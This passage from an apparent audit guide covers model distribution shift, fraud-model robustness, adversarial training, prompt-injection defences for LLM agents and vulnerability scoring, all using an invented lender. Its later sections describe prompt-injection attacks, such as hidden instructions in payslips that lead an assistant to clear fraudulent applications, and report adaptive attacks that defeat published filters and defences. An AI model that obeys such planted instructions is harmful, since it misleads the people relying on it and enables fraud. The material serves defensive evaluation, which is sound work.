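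Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, deal with this by comparing the relation between input and outcome only where old and new cases overlap. They define a shared mix, which gives most weight to kinds of case that are common in both periods. Write E_old(m) for the model's average error if cases came in mix m and the old relation between input and outcome still held, and E_new(m) for the same average under the new relation. The total increase in error is then

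E_new(new mix) − E_old(old mix) = [E_old(shared) − E_old(old mix)] + [E_new(shared) − E_old(shared)] + [E_new(new mix) − E_new(shared)]

The first bracket, which compares the shared mix with the old mix, is large if difficult but familiar cases have become more common. The middle bracket is large if the model now makes more mistakes on the same kinds of cases. The last bracket measures the harm from cases that were rare or absent in the old data.

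The researchers tried this on models that use US census records to predict whether someone has a job. They created three problems and repaired each one based on the decomposition.

| Problem with the training data | Main source of the loss | Repair | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too many people aged 25 or under | Difficult cases more common | Reweight the data | 69% → 80% |
| No record of education | Changed relation | Add education | 61% → 70% |
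| Nobody over 25 | Unfamiliar cases | Collect data on all ages | 66% → 73% |

In the education example, the researchers trained the model in West Virginia and used it in Maryland, where people tend to be better educated. The training data didn't include education, so people with identical records had different chances of having a job in the two states. Adding education to the West Virginia data solved the problem, so the researchers didn't have to collect enough data in Maryland to train a new model.

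These results are encouraging, but the researchers designed the problems themselves. An auditor who doesn't know the cause may find a loss spread over all three brackets. Cai and colleagues also acknowledge that the division between the two brackets for changes in mix is somewhat arbitrary.

Wang's procedure for credit models handles overlap by first removing customer segments that exist in only one period. It then adjusts the shares of the remaining segments, reweights the other inputs and treats whatever is left as deterioration of the model. For example, if the lender had started lending to small businesses after the model's release, Wang would leave those businesses out of the comparison and suggest monitoring them separately, perhaps with their own threshold or a temporary limit on volume.

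The procedure stops once changes in the mix explain enough of the drop. That may suit a bank deciding whether to rebuild a model, but the invented lender's claim covers current applications, so a drop caused by new applicants still counts against that claim. Wang has tested the procedure only in simulations.

### How often the relation itself changes

In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues applied Cai and colleagues' decomposition to five datasets of census and traffic records. They examined 169 pairs of settings, such as two US states, between which accuracy fell by more than eight points. In 87% of the pairs, a change in the relation between inputs and outcome accounted for more than half of the drop (the paper's introduction gives 80%). The researchers suspect this is because tables often leave out variables that matter, whereas a photograph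 usually contains most of what someone needs to label it.

Most of these comparisons were between places, while the invented lender's model got worse over time. In the one comparison across time that Liu and colleagues describe in detail, between 2010 and 2017, a changed relation explained only 13% of the drop. The headline figure may therefore overstate how dominant concept shift is over time. But an auditor should expect the relation to change more often in fraud screening, because fraudsters, unlike census respondents, have a reason to fool the model.

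When the relation between inputs and outcome has changed, the model needs new information, either recent labels or a missing variable. Liu and colleagues tried both on a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000. They trained it in California and used it in Puerto Rico, where accuracy was about ten points lower. Many of the new mistakes were on college-educated people in business and education jobs. Labelling 250 people from the worst-affected group improved accuracy more than labelling 250 people chosen at random.

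This group's jobs depend on communication, so the researchers guessed that language mattered and added a variable for English proficiency. The gap shrank to about two points. But the same variable made no significant difference when they applied the California model in South Dakota, so a variable that narrows the gap in one place may not help in another.

Distributionally robust optimisation trains a model to perform well in the worst case among a range of possible shifts, rather than on average. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023; last revised August 2025), an expanded version of the earlier study, compared 45 methods on eight datasets and found that robust methods did no better than ordinary ones. The choice of underlying model and its settings mattered more than the range of shifts the method prepared for. An auditor should therefore be sceptical if a client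 proposes a "robust" training method without evidence that it suits the shift in question.

### Misleading patterns

A model can also fail because it learned a pattern that was never a good reason for its answer. If one gang sent most of its applications at night, the invented lender's model might have learned to flag night-time applications. It would catch that gang but miss gangs that apply at noon, and it would also flag honest shift workers who apply at night.

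An auditor can test for this by changing only the time on a set of applications. If many scores change substantially, the model relies on the time. The auditor can also run Cai and colleagues' decomposition on selected inputs. If the relation between those inputs and the outcome differs a lot between the two periods, the inputs may be a poor basis for prediction.

Removing the suspect input is the simplest repair, but the model may be able to infer it from other inputs. For example, if the phone line closes at six, the model might infer the time from whether someone applied by phone or online. It takes longer to collect examples that break the pattern, such as honest applications made at night and frauds made during the day, but this avoids the problem. The auditor should check that the pattern is misleading, since removing a useful input lowers recall.

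Making a model represent old and new data similarly isn't a reliable repair. Domain-adversarial training does this by training a neural network until a classifier can't easily distinguish its representations of old cases from those of new ones. Cai and colleagues examined this technique on satellite photographs, with training images from before 2013 and test images from 2016 onwards. The network's representations of old and new images did become more similar, but the relation between those representations and the correct answers changed more, and overall accuracy was no better than with ordinary training.

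### Moving the threshold, using people and narrowing the use

While the invented lender waits for better data, the quickest way to limit the damage is to lower the threshold. Suppose its model could reach 80% recall by flagging 5% of legitimate applications instead of 3%. Staff would have to check 990 more legitimate applications a month, and the model would still exceed the 3% false-alarm limit in the lender's claim.

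The lender could lower the threshold only for applicants with short credit histories, where the model does worst. This would require fewer extra checks, but honest applicants in that group would wait longer for their loans. Owotogbe and colleagues warn that measures to improve robustness can reduce fairness or accuracy, or raise costs, so the auditor should report these effects along with the gain in recall.

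Abstention means the model leaves a case undecided and passes it to a person. It works if the model is unsure about the cases it gets wrong and if staff have the time and skill to judge them. The invented lender's staff already check the applications with the highest scores, so sending them the next-highest ones would amount to lowering the threshold, and would not catch a fraudster whose application gets a very low score. A domain classifier could pick out unfamiliar applications instead, but it would miss fraudsters who imitate ordinary applicants well. Staff couldn't check every applicant with a short history, because there are now 20,000 a month.

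A related method, conformal prediction, returns several possible answers when a model is unsure. Developers can set it to include the correct answer, say, 90% of the time. The standard guarantee assumes that new cases resemble those used to set it up, but measuring how much the inputs have changed won't show how badly the guarantee has failed. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) lists three tasks whose inputs shifted by the same amount on average, but whose changes in accuracy ranged from a loss of 8.7 points to a gain of 63.4.

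If no repair works quickly enough, the owner can narrow the permitted use or switch the system off. According to *Automated Interpretation of Lung Sounds by Deep Learning in Children With Asthma*, a widely used sepsis-alert system had to be deactivated during the COVID-19 pandemic because it couldn't handle the change in patients. The invented lender could stop lending online to people with short credit histories until it had a better model. That would prevent many frauds but turn away 19,800 honest applicants a month, and some fraudsters would invent or steal longer histories.

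### Updating hospital models

Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) studied the benefits and dangers of retraining in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*. They used records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals to build a model that predicts whether a patient will die in hospital within two weeks. They trained it on data from 2010 to 2018 and simulated its use in 2019 and 2020. They applied maximum mean discrepancy to the model's outputs to detect shift without waiting for outcomes.

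Some apparently important changes did no harm. Two hospitals switched to a more sensitive test for troponin, a sign of heart damage, and the detector found no shift. But at another hospital, a change in how often doctors ordered a different blood test, BNP, coincided with a fall of 0.26 in the AUROC for patients with nervous-system diseases.

The researchers then updated the model whenever they detected a shift, which worked better than updating at fixed intervals. The best version used the latest 60 days of data. They report that during the pandemic its AUROC was 0.44 higher than that of a model they never updated.

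This figure is hard to believe. AUROC cannot exceed 1, so the unchanged model would have scored at most 0.56, barely better than guessing, although the original model had scored between 0.75 and 0.87 on the main groups of diagnoses. The paper doesn't explain such a large drop. The study supports updating in response to shift, but an auditor shouldn't promise a client a gain of that size.

Its evidence on the dangers of retraining is more useful. Training for longer during updates led to overfitting, in which a model learns accidental details of its training data, and to catastrophic forgetting, in which it loses what it learned earlier. More data could also hurt. The more community hospital data the researchers used to fine-tune the model, the worse it performed at academic hospitals. One hospital got its best results when the training data left out another hospital's patients.

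*TRACE* (2026) shows that a replacement model can become less accurate for the original population even if the relation between input and outcome hasn't changed. It proposes a score, based on how much the model and its inputs have changed, to help decide whether a replacement is safe to release. In tests on artificial data and images, the score correlated strongly with the actual loss of performance. The score could serve as a warning, but an auditor with labelled old cases can test the new model on them directly.

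### Repairing the invented lender's model

Retraining too soon could also make the invented lender's model worse. Of the 130 frauds the model misses in a month, only half have come to light when the auditor first counts. If the developers retrained immediately, they would label the other 65 as legitimate and teach the model to approve the kind of fraud it already misses. They should wait as long for labels as the auditor did when measuring recall, and add to the training data the frauds that investigators find in random checks of unflagged applications.

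The diagnosis narrows the choice of repairs. The auditor found no broken feed, and a change in the frequency of fraud cannot have lowered recall. Reweighting the old training data addresses only the change in mix, and even if it recovered all three of those points, recall would be 77%, still below the claim. The remaining loss is among applicants with short histories, and the old data contain few examples of the tricks that fraudsters in that group now use. The lender therefore needs recent labels, and its investigators should spend most of their time on that group.

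The developers retrain the model on old applications together with recent ones whose outcomes are known. They hold back some recent frauds for testing, and the new model catches 81% of them when the threshold is set to flag 3% of legitimate applications. If recall is still 85% among applicants with long histories, it must have risen from 57.5% to 75% among those with short ones.

The auditor should also run the new model on the frauds from the release test, in case it no longer catches older tricks that fraudsters might use again. If it now misses many of them, the developers can give the old cases more weight and retrain. Adding a missing variable might also help. For example, if investigators found that many of the missed frauds used phone numbers registered only days earlier, the lender could buy data on the age of phone numbers and add it to the model.

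Even when retraining works, the labels it uses are several months old, so fraudsters have had time to change their methods again. If recall keeps falling soon after each update, the lender will need either a faster source of labels, such as weekly checks of a random sample of short-history applications, or a variable that fraudsters find harder to fake.

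## Choosing defences against deliberate attack

After retraining, the invented lender's model recognises recent frauds, but fraudsters can still edit an application until it passes. In the attack test, run before the retraining, a quarter of the frauds that the model had caught escaped detection once testers changed the applicant's income, occupation or years in the job. Making the model harder to fool is often expensive and rarely a complete defence, so an auditor should first ask whether the lender can stop attackers from controlling the input. If not, the auditor should ask whether the lender can make their attempts costly or easy to spot, or reduce what they gain from a success. The auditor should consider changing the model itself only after these options.

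### Checking the input against outside sources

The attack on the invented lender worked because the model relied on answers that nobody had checked. If the lender got each applicant's income and employment dates from their bank or employer, a fraudster could no longer enter false ones. Occupation would be the only answer left to alter, and an auditor could quickly try all 12 occupations to find exactly which frauds could still get through.

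External verification also works against more skilled attackers, because a better search for inputs that fool the model doesn't help someone who can't change the inputs. But fraudsters may respond by forging payslips, recruiting a dishonest employer or stealing the identity of someone with a good income. The lender also has to pay for the checks, honest applicants wait longer, and self-employed people have no employer to confirm what they earn.

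Raff and colleagues describe a fraud involving a government tax office in China, which used face recognition to confirm the identity of people submitting invoices. Criminals stole photographs of other people, animated them with deepfake software and obtained $77 million. Raff and colleagues suggest a different identity check that might have prevented the fraud, in which people register in person and each receive a cryptographic key, a secret code that nobody can copy from a photograph.

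Input checks take fewer resources. Simple rules can reject an application whose monthly and yearly incomes disagree, but a fraudster who knows the rules can usually satisfy them. Raff and colleagues therefore recommend rules that make other defences harder to get around. For example, a fraudster might get past the invented lender's model by stating a higher income, but gains little if the higher figure also triggers a request for a payslip.

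Raff and colleagues suggest protecting training data by cryptographically signing each record together with its label. If anyone later alters either one, the signature no longer matches, and the developers can go back to an earlier copy. This wouldn't stop the group that repays small loans to mislead the next version of the model, because its records are genuine when the lender signs them.

### Making attacks slower, easier to spot and less profitable

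A rate limit restricts how often someone can query a system. If an attack needs 1,000 queries and the limit is ten a day, it takes 100 days from one account but only one day from 100 accounts. The limit should apply to something hard to obtain in bulk, such as a verified bank account, rather than an email address. Rate limits can block honest people, such as a couple who apply separately from the same computer.

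Regular retraining can make an attack stop working before the attacker finishes developing it. Raff and colleagues suggest training a new model every quarter as a slow version of this defence. Quarterly retraining does little against a fraudster who needs only ten tries in one afternoon.

They also recommend checking a random sample of the model's decisions by hand to estimate the highest likely rate of undetected attacks. If investigators check 300 random cases thoroughly and find no attacks, attacks probably make up less than 1% of the total. That would reassure many companies, but not the invented lender, because only 1% of its applications are fraudulent.

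A company can also limit the damage from each successful attack. If the invented lender capped first loans at £2,000 instead of £20,000, a fraudster would need ten approvals to steal the same amount. But honest customers who need more would go elsewhere, and a patient group of fraudsters could still repay their first loans to qualify for larger ones.

Human review can help if the reviewer has information that the model lacks. For example, a reviewer may discover that an applicant's income is false by phoning the employer, but not by reading the form alone. Reviewers also need to see the applications used in an attack. The invented lender's staff check only flagged applications, so they never see an attack that the model fails to flag. Reviewing every loan above a certain size would close this gap but take more staff time.

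### When a robust model is worth the cost

Raff and colleagues argue that most companies don't need a robust model (one that attackers cannot reliably manipulate), because attacks are unlikely or controls outside the model work better. They think the main realistic threat that a typical company cannot easily handle in other ways is an attacker who alters inputs without full knowledge of the model. Attackers with full knowledge have probably already broken into the company and have easier ways to do harm. For example, someone who could secretly alter a hospital's scans to fool a cancer detector could more easily change the patient's medical record.

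They support this with a simple cost model. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, p the share of cases that are attacks, and z the accuracy lost by making the model robust. An ordinary error costs c_n and a successful attack costs c_a. The model assumes that every attack fools the ordinary model, while the robust model makes errors at the same rate whether or not someone is attacking it. Leaving aside the cost of training, the two models are equally good when

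c_n(1 − p)(1 − A) + c_a·p = c_n(1 − p)(1 − A + z) + c_a·p(1 − A + z)

If ordinary errors and successful attacks do equal harm, this simplifies to z = A·p. If accuracy is 95% and attacks occur in 1% of cases, a robust model is worth using only if it loses less than 0.95 percentage points of accuracy.

Training costs raise the bar further. If a robust model costs an extra D per prediction, an error has to cost at least

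D ÷ (A·p − z)

Suppose a company spends an extra £60,000 a year on a robust model that makes 600,000 predictions, so D is 10p per prediction. If accuracy falls by half a point, each error must cost at least £22 for the robust model to pay for itself. If accuracy falls by a full point, the model can't pay for itself, however much each error costs.

The conclusion depends heavily on assuming that all errors cost the same. If a successful attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary error, the acceptable loss of accuracy in the first example rises from 0.95 to 8.7 points. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that the costs can differ by orders of magnitude. An honest borrower approved by mistake may return the money, while a fraudster may have sent it abroad. The invented lender would also have to replace accuracy with separate costs for missed frauds and false alarms.

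Their estimates of how likely each attack is rest largely on judgement. They cite research in which attackers with partial knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time, against 100% for those with full knowledge. But in the loan-data experiments by Djilani and colleagues, attacks prepared on one substitute model did as much damage as direct attacks, so partial knowledge may be enough to defeat some fraud models.

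Raff and colleagues recommend robust models for governments, banks and other financial institutions, and successful companies whose models become part of other companies' products. Robustness may also be necessary if the attacker can study a copy of the model. Anyone could install the antivirus program Cylance and examine it, so when researchers found that adding certain harmless text to malicious files fooled it, a robust model was one of the few workable remedies.

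The main objection to their argument is that the likelihood of attack can change. As a company closes easier routes of attack, manipulating the model may become the easiest one left, which is why Raff and colleagues want companies to include robustness in their long-term plans. Attacks may also become easier as AI improves. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) found that every language model they attacked was significantly less resistant to more capable attacking AIs. A company that decides not to harden a model therefore needs to set a date for reviewing that decision.

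### Adversarial training

The most common way to make a model robust is adversarial training, in which developers attack the model while they train it. Ordinary training adjusts the model's internal values, written θ, to reduce the average penalty for wrong answers. Adversarial training reduces the average penalty on the worst version of each case that the attacker could produce:

minimise over θ: average over (x, y) of the maximum, over all x′ in A(x), of ℓ(f_θ(x′), y)

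A(x) is again the set of altered versions of x, and ℓ is the penalty. The software takes a small batch of training cases and searches for changes that fool the current model. It then adjusts the model to answer the altered cases correctly and repeats this with the next batch. It has to search again each time because the model has changed and old attacks may no longer work.

The search makes training slow. With ten steps of projected gradient descent per batch, training requires about 11 gradient calculations per batch instead of one. Raff and colleagues say it takes 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary training, but they take this much higher figure from a 2018 paper.

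Robust training usually lowers accuracy because the model learns to rely less on clues that attackers can fake. Suppose many careless fraudsters admit they started their job last month. An ordinary model uses this clue, but a robust one gives it little weight because a smarter fraudster would lie. The robust model will catch more of the liars but may miss more of the careless fraudsters.

This training also protects only against the kinds of changes the developers included. If they trained the invented lender's model against false incomes and occupations, a fraudster with a stolen identity could still get through. Training on a fixed collection of old attacks is weaker still, because the model may learn to recognise those examples without becoming harder to fool in general.

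For a model made of decision trees, the developers could search for altered frauds that the model fails to detect, add them to the training data with the label "fraud", retrain, and search again. They should keep some attack methods out of training so that an auditor can test whether the protection also works against methods that weren't used in training.

### Retests of published defences

A defence can fail a retest even if its vendor has impressive test results, as vendors usually do. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, retested 12 published defences for language models, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original tests. None was robust, and attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. In the scenarios where the researchers also compared their automated search with human attackers, the search succeeded in 69%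 and the people in all of them.

The original tests of the 12 defences had mostly used fixed attacks or automated searches that ignored how the defence worked. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and used a lot of computing power, and in some tests they could see a filter's confidence score for whether a text was malicious. Their success rates therefore apply to a determined and well-informed attacker. The rates also come from different tests, so they don't show which defence is best.

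Other researchers have found similar problems. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) summarises an earlier study in which attacks got past each of eight prompt-injection defences more than half the time. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), fixed attacks on a small model succeeded 21.7% of the time on average across several defences, while adaptive attacks succeeded 41.8% of the time.

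An auditor should therefore treat a vendor's figure as evidence about little beyond the attacks in the vendor's test. The auditor needs to know whether the attackers knew about the defence, whether they could revise their attacks, and how many tries they had. The number of tries alone can change the result greatly. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks, where prompt injection succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt and 63% with 100.

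### Comparing defences for language-model applications

Prompt injection resembles an older problem with databases, in which attackers typed commands into web forms and the database ran them. Programmers solved it by sending commands and user data separately, so that the database never treats data as a command. Narisetty and colleagues point out that language models have no such boundary, because they read instructions and documents as a single stream of text. As a result, none of the usual defences gives complete protection.

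| Defence | What it does | What it leaves exposed | Cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | Blocks text that looks like an attack | Attacks that look like ordinary data | Removes harmless text that the agent needs |
| Training against injection | Teaches the model to ignore instructions in outside material | Attacks unlike those in training | Small in some tests |
| Marking untrusted text | Shows the model which text came from outside | Most attacks adapted to it | Little |
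| Restricted permissions | Allows only the actions that the task requires | Harmful use of permitted actions, and false text | High if the task changes along the way |
| Approval | Asks a person before important actions | Requests that people approve out of habit | Delays and staff time |

Filters are easy to install, and Nasr and colleagues still consider them useful against unsophisticated attackers. But an attack can resemble ordinary text. In their tests, one successful injection was a note claiming that company policy required staff to delete a file whenever they rescheduled a meeting. A filter strict enough to block such notes would also block genuine policy notes.

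Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, showed that even a modest attacker can get around filters. They had a language model write injections and revise them over six rounds, using only each injection's success rate as feedback. When the agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, an old and fairly weak model, a filter called PIGuard stopped every fixed attack but let 28% of the adapted ones succeed. When the agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, adapting the attacks raised their success rate from 0% to only 4.6%, so the result depends greatly on the agent's model. PIGuard and another filter, ProtectAI, also reduced the number of ordinary tasks that agents completed by a quarter to a half.

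It is unclear whether several filters are much better than one. *Beyond Pattern Matching* argues that an attacker would find it harder to evade detectors that work in different ways. But Nasr and colleagues also got past combinations of filters. A client who buys a second filter should therefore ask for evidence that it stops adapted attacks that the first misses.

Output filters can be more reliable if they look for something specific. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. Ordinary program code that checked each reply before the user saw it let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. This is a good way to stop a chatbot from revealing a known password, but a program can't so easily recognise bad advice or a misleading summary.

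Training a model to resist injection has the same limit as adversarial training for classifiers. Meta SecAlign, a version of Meta's Llama model trained to ignore instructions in outside material, had a reported attack success rate of 2% with fixed attacks, but Nasr and colleagues raised it to 96%. Their attacks also succeeded more than 95% of the time against spotlighting, which puts special symbols around outside material, and against a method that repeats the user's request after it.

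Restricted permissions limit what an agent can do even after an attacker has fooled it. Progent checks each action against a list of permitted ones, which a language model writes and updates. CaMeL turns the user's request into a fixed program before the agent reads any outside material, and tracks where each piece of information came from. In tests by Ma and colleagues, CaMeL gave the best protection overall but reduced usefulness more than any other defence on four of the five models. Progent let 7.7% of adapted attacks succeed on GPT-4o-mini and reduced the task completion rate by at most seven percentage points.

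That drawback can be much greater when an agent has to change its plan. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) has 60 tasks in which the agent discovers necessary steps along the way and has to follow some legitimate instructions from outside, such as a shopping site's request to log in before paying. The results below are for agents running on GPT-4o, tested only against fixed attacks.

| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Attack success rate |
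|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 38% |
| Spotlighting | 55% | 28% |
| ProtectAI (filter) | 0% | 1% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 10% | 2% |
| Progent (permissions) | 7% | 2% |
| DRIFT (permissions) | 30% | 1% |
| CaMeL (permissions) | 0% | 0% |

CaMeL stopped every attack but completed no tasks. Its developers, as cited by Narisetty and colleagues, reported that it completed 77% of tasks under attack on an older benchmark, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Only six of that benchmark's 97 tasks required a change of plan. An auditor should therefore measure usefulness on the client's own tasks. *AgentDyn* may also understate the usefulness of these systems, because the researchers told the agents never to ask the user for confirmation, and asking might have let some tasks continue in practice.

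The evidence that permission controls resist adaptive attacks is encouraging but thin. Narisetty and colleagues attacked an agent protected by Progent, disguising each malicious action as a routine step that someone had already authorised. Only 2.6% of these attacks succeeded, compared with 4.2% of ordinary ones, so the disguise probably weakened the attack. Progent also reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 45% to 27% and required about 15 times as many calls to the language model. The test used one small model and has not been peer reviewed, and the researchers' company builds security tools on the same principle. *AutoDojo* and *AgentDyn* also have conflicts of interest, because they test defences, including DRIFT and PIGuard, that some of their own researchers developed.

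Permissions can't stop an attacker from misusing an action that the task requires. They also can't stop the assistant from making false statements. If text in a payslip caused the hypothetical lender's assistant to report that the employer had confirmed the applicant's income, an investigator might approve a fraudulent application even though the assistant had taken no forbidden action.

Narrower requests are another easy protection. Ma and colleagues found that 17% of adapted attacks succeeded against PIGuard when the user specified exactly what to do, but 54% succeeded when the user left the choice of action to outside material, such as a to-do list on a web page. The invented lender's investigators would be safer asking the assistant whether the income on a payslip matches the form than telling it to do whatever the applicant's documents require.

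The last option is to have a person approve important actions. This lets an agent do work that a strict permission system would block, but Narisetty and colleagues warn of approval fatigue. If an employee sees 200 requests a day and one in 2,000 is malicious, a malicious request arrives about once every ten working days, and by then the employee may be approving everything. Approval works better if the agent asks rarely and shows the evidence behind each request.

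The invented lender could remove its assistant's riskiest action, marking applications as checked, and leave that step to investigators. It would then need no approval system for that action. A hidden instruction in a payslip could no longer clear a fraudulent application by itself, although it could still mislead an investigator who reads the assistant's answer.

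## Ranking findings and recommending a set of mitigations

The hypothetical lender's auditor has several failures to report and at least one possible remedy for each. The lender can't pay for every remedy at once, and some cost more than they save, so the auditor has to rank the failures and then choose a combination of remedies to recommend.

### What makes a finding urgent

Owotogbe and colleagues want auditors to record each problem's status, the action it requires and the evidence for judging whether it is resolved. Problems take priority if they are likely to have serious or repeated consequences, or to affect many users. Problems that are hard to detect also get higher priority, because a failure that nobody notices continues to do damage.

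Suppose each missed fraud costs €2,000 on average. The invented lender's main findings might then look like this:

| Finding | Extra frauds missed per month | Monthly loss | When the lender would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall has fallen from 82% to 74% | 40 | €80,000 | After 6 months |
| A fifth of fraudsters edit their applications until they pass | 18.5 | €37,000 | After 18 months |
| Hidden instructions make the assistant clear flagged applications | 5 | €10,000 | After 12 months |
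| The credit bureau fails for a day, once every two years | 0.25 | €500 | Within an hour |

The ranking depends on which column the auditor uses. A bureau failure that halved recall would cost about €12,000 in a day, far more than any other finding, but it is so rare that it comes last. The fall in recall has the largest monthly loss, but the lender would lose more before noticing the edited applications (€666,000) than before noticing the fall in recall (€480,000). Both are hard to notice because the losses look like ordinary bad loans.

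Auditors need to count the people affected separately from the financial loss. A missed fraud costs the lender the same whether the fraudster invented an identity or stole one, but a stolen identity also leaves a real person with a debt they never took on.

Only the first row comes mainly from test results. The others depend on guesses about how often something will happen, and the auditor should label them as guesses.

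### A published scoring scheme

Security testers usually rank software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). It gives each flaw a score from 0 to 10, based on how easily an attacker can exploit the flaw and how much doing so would damage confidentiality, integrity and availability.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, has extended CVSS to AI agents. Version 0.8 of its scheme, AIVSS, came out in March 2026, according to Huang's *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (2026). An assessor starts with the flaw's CVSS score and rates the agent on ten characteristics, such as whether it acts without human approval, how powerful its tools are and whether it remembers earlier sessions. Each characteristic gets 0, 0.5 or 1. Then

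uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (sum of the ratings ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS score = (CVSS score + uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists, and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or no mitigation, 0.83 for partial mitigation, and 0.67 for strong, validated mitigation. Scores from 4.0 to 6.9 count as Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 as High, and 9.0 or higher as Critical.

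Suppose an assessor gives the hidden-instruction flaw in the invented lender's assistant a CVSS score of 5.0, and the ten ratings add up to 4. With a working demonstration and no mitigation, the uplift is 5 × 0.4 × 0.97 = 1.94, and the final score is 6.9, or Medium. If the assessor judged the assistant's logs poor rather than patchy, that rating would rise by 0.5 and the final score would be 7.2, or High, so the lender might treat the flaw quite differently because of one debatable judgment.

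OWASP warns that the scores give only an order. The step from 5 to 6 doesn't mean the same increase in harm or financial loss as the step from 9 to 10, so assessors should not average scores or rank flaws by decimals within a band. But the bands separate flaws poorly. Of the scheme's ten worked examples, seven are Critical and three High, although their CVSS scores range from 2.1 to 9.4. Under the scheme's rule, an agent that shuts off a city's water supply (9.2) and a deepfake used to extort a chief executive (9.3) are equally urgent.

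The scheme is more useful for choosing the type of remedy. In one example, an attacker gradually changes an assistant's goal through conversation. The flaw's CVSS score is only 2.1, but the uplift raises it to 7.1. OWASP advises limiting what the agent can do in such cases, because most of the risk comes from its powers rather than the underlying flaw. That supports no longer letting the lender's assistant mark applications as checked.

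### Where the scores come from

Any weakness in the CVSS score carries over into the AIVSS score. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026), which scores threats to a healthcare system, takes its inputs from known software flaws. If no known flaw matches a new threat to a language model, it adapts the ratings of a similar flaw and documents the reasons. This is sensible, but another assessor might choose a different flaw.

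*Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (2024) points out that an AI flaw can make decisions worse without directly affecting confidentiality, integrity or availability. For example, a fraudster can edit an application until it passes the invented lender's fraud model, without stealing data or taking the system down. The fall in recall is even harder to score, because CVSS scores depend partly on how an attacker reaches the system, and dataset shift involves no attacker.

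Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, used three language models to score 56 attacks on language models with CVSS and three other schemes, and found that the scores varied little from one attack to another. They averaged and rounded the models' scores and reviewed the reasoning themselves. Averaging and rounding can remove real differences, so they may account for some of the similarity. In a check on nine known software flaws, the models' CVSS ratings fully matched the existing ones in seven cases, but their ratings under a scheme called SSVC matched in only one.

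SSVC sorts flaws with a decision tree suited to the organisation that has to act on them. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2021) suggested that SSVC fits machine learning better than CVSS does. OWASP is now developing a version of SSVC for AI agents, to be used alongside OWASP's own scores.

### Expected loss

A plain estimate of expected loss uses quantities that AIVSS leaves out:

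expected monthly loss = attempts per month × share that succeed × loss per success

If ten fraudsters a month hide instructions in payslips attached to flagged applications, and half succeed, the hypothetical lender loses 10 × 50% × €2,000 = €10,000 a month. With 100 fraudsters it would lose €100,000, but the AIVSS score would stay at 6.9 because the formula doesn't include the number of attacks, the number of people affected or the money lost.

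Auditors can also add up the expected losses from different findings, as long as they don't count the same frauds twice, and compare the total with the price of a remedy. AIVSS can't support that comparison. Its mitigation factor is 0.67 for any strong mitigation, whether it stops 90% of attacks or 99.9%. OWASP calls this value provisional and expects to adjust it as organisations report results.

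A single figure for expected loss can look precise even when the number of attempts is a guess, so the auditor should calculate it for a low and a high guess. The figure is also the same for a steady loss of €10,000 a month and a 1% monthly chance of losing €1 million, even though a €1 million loss might bankrupt a small lender.

The sum also doesn't show which company bears each cost. The bank that buys the hypothetical lender's loans bears most of the cost of missed frauds, while the lender pays for the mitigations. A mitigation that leaves the two companies better off in total could therefore look like a pure expense to the lender, unless the bank agrees to share the cost.

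Some harms have no obvious price. For example, an honest applicant who waits a week for a loan may miss a rent payment, which won't appear in the lender's accounts. Reporting these harms in their own units, such as people affected or days of delay, is clearer than inventing a price for each. The parties can then set limits that apply regardless of any savings, as they did with the 3% cap on false alarms.

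Expected loss is the better basis for ranking the fraud model's findings because the lender has data on frauds and losses. AIVSS is more useful for a new agent with no record of attacks, provided the auditor shows how the ratings led to the score.

### The invented lender's choice

The auditor compares four options for the fraud model. The first is retraining it on recent frauds, and the second is adversarial training. The third is external verification of the applicant's income, occupation and years in the job, and the fourth combines retraining with verification. In each case, the threshold flags 3% of legitimate applications, so the number of false alarms stays the same.

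The auditor assumes that 20% of fraudsters adapt their applications to get past the model, which accounts for 100 of the 500 frauds each month. Overall recall is then 80% of the recall on ordinary fraudsters plus 20% of the recall on those who adapt.

| Option | Recall, ordinary fraudsters | Recall, adapting fraudsters | Overall recall | Monthly cost | Net monthly gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
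| No change | 74% | 55.5% | 70.3% | – | – |
| Retraining | 81% | 60.75% | 76.95% | €15,000 | €51,500 |
| Adversarial training | 72% | 65% | 70.6% | €20,000 | −€17,000 |
| External verification | 74% | 72% | 73.6% | €25,000 | €8,000 |
| Retraining and verification | 81% | 79% | 80.6% | €40,000 | €63,000 |

The net gain is €2,000 for each additional fraud caught, minus the cost of the option. Retraining, for example, catches 28 more of the 400 ordinary frauds and 5.25 more of the 100 adapted ones. These 33.25 frauds are worth €66,500, which leaves €51,500 after the €15,000 cost of retraining.

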